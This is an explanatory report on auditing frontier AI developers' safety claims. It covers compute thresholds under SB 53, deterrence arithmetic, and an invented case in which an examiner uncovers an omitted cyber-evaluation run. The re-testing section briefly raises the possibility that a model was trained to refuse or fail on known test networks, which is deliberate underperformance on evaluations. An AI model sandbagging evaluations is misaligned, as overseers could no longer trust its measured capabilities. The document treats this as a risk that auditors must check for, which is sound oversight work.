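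Securities law still protects investors, not the public. According to the complaint by the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophic incident could cause more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. A danger on that scale would matter to any investor. But if a company hid a danger that might kill a few members of the public without much affecting its profits, investors might have no claim.

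### Models that fall below the compute threshold

In December 2026 Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that a rule based only on that figure could miss capable models, and that such a rule had already left an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

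SB 53's ban on false statements doesn't apply to a company that has never started training a model above the compute threshold. Even for a company that has, the main ban covers only statements about catastrophic risk from its frontier models, meaning those above the threshold. It probably wouldn't cover a false claim about a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations.

A second California ban might still cover that claim. It prohibits false statements about whether a large developer has followed its own safety framework. The law only requires the framework to cover models above the threshold, but a company may choose to include smaller ones. A court would then have to decide whether the ban applies to false statements about the voluntary part.

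Developers can't avoid the threshold by splitting up the training. If the original run uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations and later reinforcement learning uses 4 × 10²⁵, SB 53 adds them together and the model is covered. That doesn't seem to bring in more Claude models, because Anthropic's figure already includes this later training, according to a clarification from the company relayed by a forum user in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

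Companies usually keep these numbers secret for competitive reasons, so a dishonest leader could understate the computing power used and put a model outside the law against false statements. Legislators seem to have anticipated part of this problem, because they require California's technology department to recommend updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and to consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify them.

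Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ operations, the figure at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk. McCandlish said the change might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible than one that would mainly burden rivals.

A measure of ability would avoid some of these problems. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Pretraining loss reflects better methods as well as more computing power. But it leaves out what the model learns from reinforcement learning, and outsiders would still need a way to check the reported number.

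### When a penalty is large enough to deter

A penalty F deters a calculating leader only if

q × F > G,

where q is the chance that the company has to pay and G is what it gains from the lie. Suppose a false safety claim lets a developer release a model a few weeks early, and this earns it an extra $100 million. Under SB 53, one violation costs at most $1 million. Even if California caught and fined the company every time, it would keep $99 million. The original $10 million cap wouldn't have been enough either.

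The table shows the chance of exposure at which lying stops being profitable, assuming the company bears the full loss every time it is exposed.

| Loss on exposure | Size of loss | Chance of exposure needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| One SB 53 violation | $1 million | No chance is high enough |
| 300 SB 53 violations | $300 million | More than 33% |
| EU fine of 3% on $10 billion of revenue | $300 million | More than 33% |
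| A 2% fall in the value of a $200 billion company | $4 billion | More than 2.5% |

By coincidence, 33% is also Dyck, Morse and Zingales's best estimate of the share of corporate fraud that normally comes to light. But exposure doesn't guarantee a penalty. If regulators win only half the exposed cases, q is about 17% and the penalty has to exceed $600 million.

The fall in share price makes the biggest difference but is also the least certain figure. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) found that companies caught falsifying their accounts lost about seven and a half times as much through damaged reputation as through all the legal penalties. Investors and lenders had a reason to stop trusting them. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), however, found that companies that broke environmental rules lost little beyond their legal costs. The people harmed by pollution are mostly not the polluter's customers.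 A developer that misled hospitals about the security of its model would probably lose business, but one that hid a danger to strangers might not lose much.

Shareholders also bear most of that loss, while a chief executive weighs her own gains and losses. Suppose the early release earns her a $10 million bonus, and she owns 0.1% of the company. A $4 billion fall in its value would cost her $4 million, leaving her about $6 million ahead even if exposure were certain. A personal fine of $5 million would still leave her about $1 million ahead. If she also had to repay the bonus, her total loss from exposure would rise to $19 million, and a 53% chance of exposure would be enough to deter her. A founder with 5% of the shares would lose $200 million from the same fall in value, so a chance of exposure above 5% would outweigh a $10 million bonus, unless he had already sold his shares.

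These calculations leave out prison and dismissal, which may frighten an executive more than any fine. They also assume that she knows the claim is false. A leader who has convinced herself that the thirty successes were a fluke won't expect to be caught in a lie, so a larger penalty may not change what she does.

Regulators can also make exposure more likely by re-testing developers' claims. If a regulator re-tested one system card in five, using the 300-prompt test that detects a tripled rate of harmful answers 95% of the time, the chance of exposure from re-testing alone would be 19%. The penalty would then have to exceed about $526 million to outweigh a $100 million gain. Re-testing every card would lower that threshold to about $105 million, still more than a hundred times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation.

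## Putting the checks together on one claim

No single check covers every way of altering a safety claim, so an examiner who has to judge one claim needs to combine several.

Suppose a system card says that a small, cheap model is "below the high-risk threshold for cyberattacks". Such claims are no longer true of leading models, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed its Astra model at the Critical level in September. The developer is again the invented one with the forty simulated networks, and its card reports six successes. A committee of directors asks an examiner to check the claim. Her findings and the staff times below are invented, but the prices for running models are real.

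### What auditors do about management override

Auditors call it "management override" when executives use their authority to get around controls that otherwise work. Two standards require auditors to test for it in every audit, even when they suspect nothing. PCAOB's *AS 2401* is the current American standard for audits of listed companies. IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

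Both standards require auditors to examine entries and late adjustments in the accounts, look for bias in management's estimates, and ask what business purpose any unusual transaction served. Neither standard covers safety claims, but an examiner can borrow these tests. For a system card, the closest equivalents are checking which runs staff excluded, how leaders interpreted the threshold, and whether the release departed from the normal procedure.

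She can also adopt the attitude that auditing standards call for. PCAOB tells auditors to assume neither that managers are honest nor that they are dishonest. IAASB wants some tests to be unpredictable and forbids designing tests to favour evidence that supports management. But PCAOB also concedes that auditors rarely authenticate documents and that colluding managers can make false evidence look persuasive. The examiner therefore needs some evidence that didn't come from the company.

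### Reading the claim

The examiner starts by saving dated copies of the card and the framework, because companies revise them and some might not disclose the changes. OpenAI (2026) lists changes made to Astra's system card on 22 and 29 September, more than two weeks after the model's release.

She then works out exactly what the claim means. OpenAI has described roughly the same level of cyber capability in several ways. Its April 2025 framework refers to attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", while a later post refers to "well-defended systems". Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and EU law, keeps the first phrase but adds "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". These differences needn't be suspicious, but a model could fall below one version of the threshold and above another.

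The invented card lists a limit of two million tokens per network, but the company allowed 50 million for a coding test in its advertising. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that a model with a 5% success rate at two million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the longest hacking task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that a leading model can complete at least 80% of the time. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that estimate from about two hours to fourteen.

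Reading the claim takes one person about two days. A routine check could have stopped here if the budgets had matched and the card had included the number of runs, the model version and a limit set before testing. The gap in budgets is a reason to continue.

### How much a warning sign proves

Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of such claims are deliberate misstatements. A suspiciously small budget appears in 80% of those and in 10% of honest claims. Among 1,000 claims, 20 are deliberate misstatements, of which 16 show the sign. So do 98 of the 980 honest claims. The chance that a claim with the sign is a deliberate misstatement is therefore

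16 ÷ (16 + 98) ≈ 14%.

Finding a second, independent sign with the same accuracy would raise the chance to about 57%. If she looked for it and didn't find it, the chance would fall to between 3% and 4%.

One sign justifies an inquiry but not an accusation, because about six in seven of the claims that show it are honest. Even with two signs, an accusation would be wrong more than four times in ten. Auditing standards are consistent with this rule. IAASB tells auditors to treat any allegation as suspected fraud, so they must look into it but need not believe it. PCAOB points out that a missing document may have been misfiled.

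The result depends heavily on the assumption that 2% of such claims are deliberate misstatements, and nobody knows the real figure. If it were 10%, one sign would raise the chance to 47%.

The signs must also be independent. If the examiner finds that the company used a small budget for its official test and left a large-budget run out of the card, she can't simply count these as two signs, because an honest company that regards long runs as experiments might do both.

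### Requesting the test records

The examiner asks for all evaluation records from the two months before release, including settings, original answers and the test plan. She gets the list of runs from the computing system, not from the testing team. The IAASB similarly requires auditors to obtain evidence that their list of accounting entries is complete.

According to the PCAOB, suspicious accounting entries tend to be made by people who don't normally make them, often at the end of the period and with little or no explanation. The equivalent here would be an evaluation run that someone outside the testing team excluded just before release without giving a reason.

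In the invented log, she finds a second full run in which the model had 50 million tokens per network and broke into thirty of the forty. Two days before release, a manager marked the run "exploratory", and the card doesn't mention it.

This step takes a specialist about two weeks, plus some of the engineers' time. If the log had shown only one run, or a second run that had crashed, the examiner could have stopped unless she had other evidence. A refusal to provide the log would have been a reason to widen the inquiry. She now needs to find out whether the thirty successes were due to chance.

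### Re-testing the model

The examiner has specialists build forty new networks of similar difficulty, in case the developer trained the model to refuse or fail on the old ones. OpenAI also built a new test for Astra, but it did so because Astra might have seen an older set of software flaws in training, which would make the model look more capable than it was.

She needs the same version of the model that staff tested, and probably the company's help to get it. OpenAI, for example, runs its tests on a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests, which isn't what ordinary customers use.

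She first repeats the published test with two million tokens per network. She decides beforehand to widen the inquiry if the model breaks into sixteen or more networks, since a gap that large from the published score of six would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The model breaks into seven, so the published score looks genuine. With 50 million tokens it breaks into 28, so the omitted run looks genuine too.

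Running the model is cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token attempt on a simulated network at about $85 for either of two Claude models. At that price, one 50-million-token attempt on each of forty networks would cost about $1,700, and ten attempts on each would cost about $17,000. NIST gave Kimi K3 ten attempts on one such network. Building forty realistic networks would probably cost much more than running the model on them.

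The examiner has to find out why the company left out a result that she can reproduce. If the model had broken into only about six networks with the larger budget, she could have asked the company to disclose the odd result and closed the inquiry.

### Interviewing staff

Fraud investigators usually question the suspect last. Fraud Magazine (2019) quotes an investigator in New Mexico who starts with the allegation, looks for evidence and interviews the complainant, victims and witnesses. She almost always waits to question the suspect so she can learn as much as possible first. This order also makes it harder for a guilty executive to invent a story that fits the evidence.

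The examiner interviews the engineers separately because, as the PCAOB warns, several people may give an auditor the same misleading explanation. She asks each engineer when they first heard the long run called "exploratory", then compares their answers with the log and their messages.

Two engineers say they planned the test as a normal one and heard it called "exploratory" only after the result. A third remembers calling it exploratory from the start. People remember events differently, so the disagreement doesn't prove that anyone lied, but the test plan supports the first two engineers.

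Fifteen interviews might take two weeks. The more serious drawback is that staff may lose their jobs if the leaders find out what they said. If dated messages had shown that everyone regarded the long run as an experiment before it began, leaving it out would have looked like poor judgment, and the examiner could have asked for a correction and stopped. If someone described senior leaders ordering staff to relabel or delete the run, the examiner would widen the inquiry.

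### Reviewing the sign-off

Next, the examiner compares the safety advisers' recommendation with the final approval and the drafts of the card. She shouldn't give the advisers' agreement too much weight, because the company's leaders may control their appointments. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, the chief executive or a designee appoints the advisers for one-year terms and decides whether to reappoint them.

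In the invented case, both results reached the chief executive. The advisers first wrote that they couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. After meeting her, they wrote that the model was below the threshold because the simulated networks had no human defenders. No one had run a new test in between. The IAASB lists a change of method or assumption without new information as a possible sign of bias.

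The advisers' new argument has some basis. AISI says its simulated networks lack active defenders and defensive software, so success on them doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-defended company. That explains why thirty successes might not cross the threshold, but not why the card reported six and left out thirty.

The examiner could treat the advisers' change of mind as a second sign of deliberate misstatement and, using the illustrative figures, put the chance of it at about 57%. That estimate may be too high, because a disorganised but honest company could also have chosen a small budget and written down its reasoning late.

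The examiner could also check the company's past safety estimates for bias. The PCAOB has auditors do this with managers' accounting estimates, by comparing last year's figures with what actually happened. The examiner could take the last five safety estimates that later evidence showed to be wrong. If honest errors are independent and equally likely in either direction, all five would understate the danger only about 3% of the time.

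This review takes perhaps a week, or longer if the company's lawyers object to releasing documents. The examiner now has enough to take to the directors. She would have had only a difference of opinion to report if the advisers had set out their reasoning before the test and the card had disclosed both results.

### Escalating

The PCAOB says auditors should report fraud involving senior management directly to the audit committee before they issue their own report. The IAASB says questions about a suspected fraud should ordinarily go to someone at least one level above those who seem to be involved. Only the board is above a chief executive. The examiner therefore reports to directors who played no part in the claim, and agrees with them how to secure the records before anyone questions the chief executive.

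When they question her, the chief executive says that criminals wouldn't spend 50 million tokens on one target. That many tokens would cost about $43 at the price of the UK institute's tests, so her reason is weak, though she may still believe it.

The examiner can write that the card omitted a run with thirty successes, that the chief executive had received both results, and that the advisers changed their recommendation without new data. She includes the chief executive's answer. She doesn't write that the chief executive committed fraud, a legal judgment that auditors don't make either.

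The directors can correct the card or delay a release without first deciding whether there was fraud. A delay could cost the company far more than the whole inquiry. If new evidence confirms the chief executive's account and the company corrects the card, the inquiry can end.

If the evidence shows that the chief executive lied, the examiner should recheck any other system card that relied on her word. Even a small fraud can matter if a senior executive is responsible, and IAASB tells auditors who find fraud to reconsider whether they can rely on what managers told them earlier.

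Directors may also refuse to act. Auditors can then consider resigning, and US law sometimes requires them to report an illegal act to the SEC. A safety examiner has no general duty to report, so before she starts, her contract should specify whether she can go to a regulator.

### What each check can see

The table shows how well each of the five checks would detect a change at each of the eight points where someone can alter a safety claim. "Direct" means the examiner could see the change or hear about it from someone who was there. "Indirect" means she might find a clue, and "blind" means the check would normally miss the change.

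| Point | Reading the claim | Test records | Re-test | Staff interviews | Sign-off review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which risks staff test | Direct | Direct | Blind | Indirect | Indirect |
| Effort to draw out ability | Indirect | Direct | Direct | Direct | Blind |
| Model version | Indirect | Direct | Indirect | Direct | Indirect |
| Runs made and reported | Blind | Direct | Indirect | Direct | Indirect |
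| Grading | Blind | Direct | Indirect | Direct | Blind |
| Reading of the threshold | Indirect | Indirect | Blind | Indirect | Direct |
| Sign-off | Blind | Blind | Blind | Indirect | Direct |
| Published text | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect | Direct |

At least two checks can directly reveal a change at any of the first five points. For the last three, only the sign-off review can do so, and it depends on documents that the leaders wrote or control. If those documents are missing or false, the examiner has to rely on clues, mostly from staff.

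Leaders can weaken every one of these checks, as well as the escalation that follows.

| Step | Hiring | Contract | Budget | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the claim | — | — | — | Remove settings or run counts from the card |
| Test records | Choose who keeps the logs | Limit which records the examiner sees | Store logs for only a short time | Black out individual runs |
| Re-test | Choose a friendly tester | Withhold the tested version | Provide too little computing power | Block publication of the score |
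| Staff interviews | Move or dismiss witnesses | Allow only approved interviewees | Pay for only a few days | Remove what staff said |
| Sign-off review | Appoint compliant advisers | Exclude drafts and board papers | Leave the advisers no time | Black out the reasons for a decision |
| Escalation | Favour friendly directors | Route reports through the chief executive | Refuse to fund further work | Send the board a shortened report |

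### Why three checks may count as two

Suppose, again for illustration, that the test records, the re-test and the sign-off review each detect 40% of misstatements. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%.

But the records and the sign-off review both use documents that the company supplies. If the leaders falsify those documents so well that both checks always fail together, the two are worth only one, and the chance falls to

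1 − 0.6² = 64%.

The same arithmetic supports Black's argument about the dozen or so controls at a large lender. Twelve independent checks that each detect 40% of misstatements would together detect 99.8%. If one executive can make all twelve miss the same misstatements, they detect only 40%. Leaders who can fool one reviewer won't always fool the next, so the detection rate of real checks usually falls between these two figures.

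A director with money for one more check should therefore ask where its evidence would come from. Another review of the same documents would leave the chance of detection at 64% if it failed whenever the first two checks did. Confidential interviews with staff whom the leaders didn't choose could raise it to 78%, if they were as likely as each of the first two checks to detect a misstatement and didn't depend on those documents.
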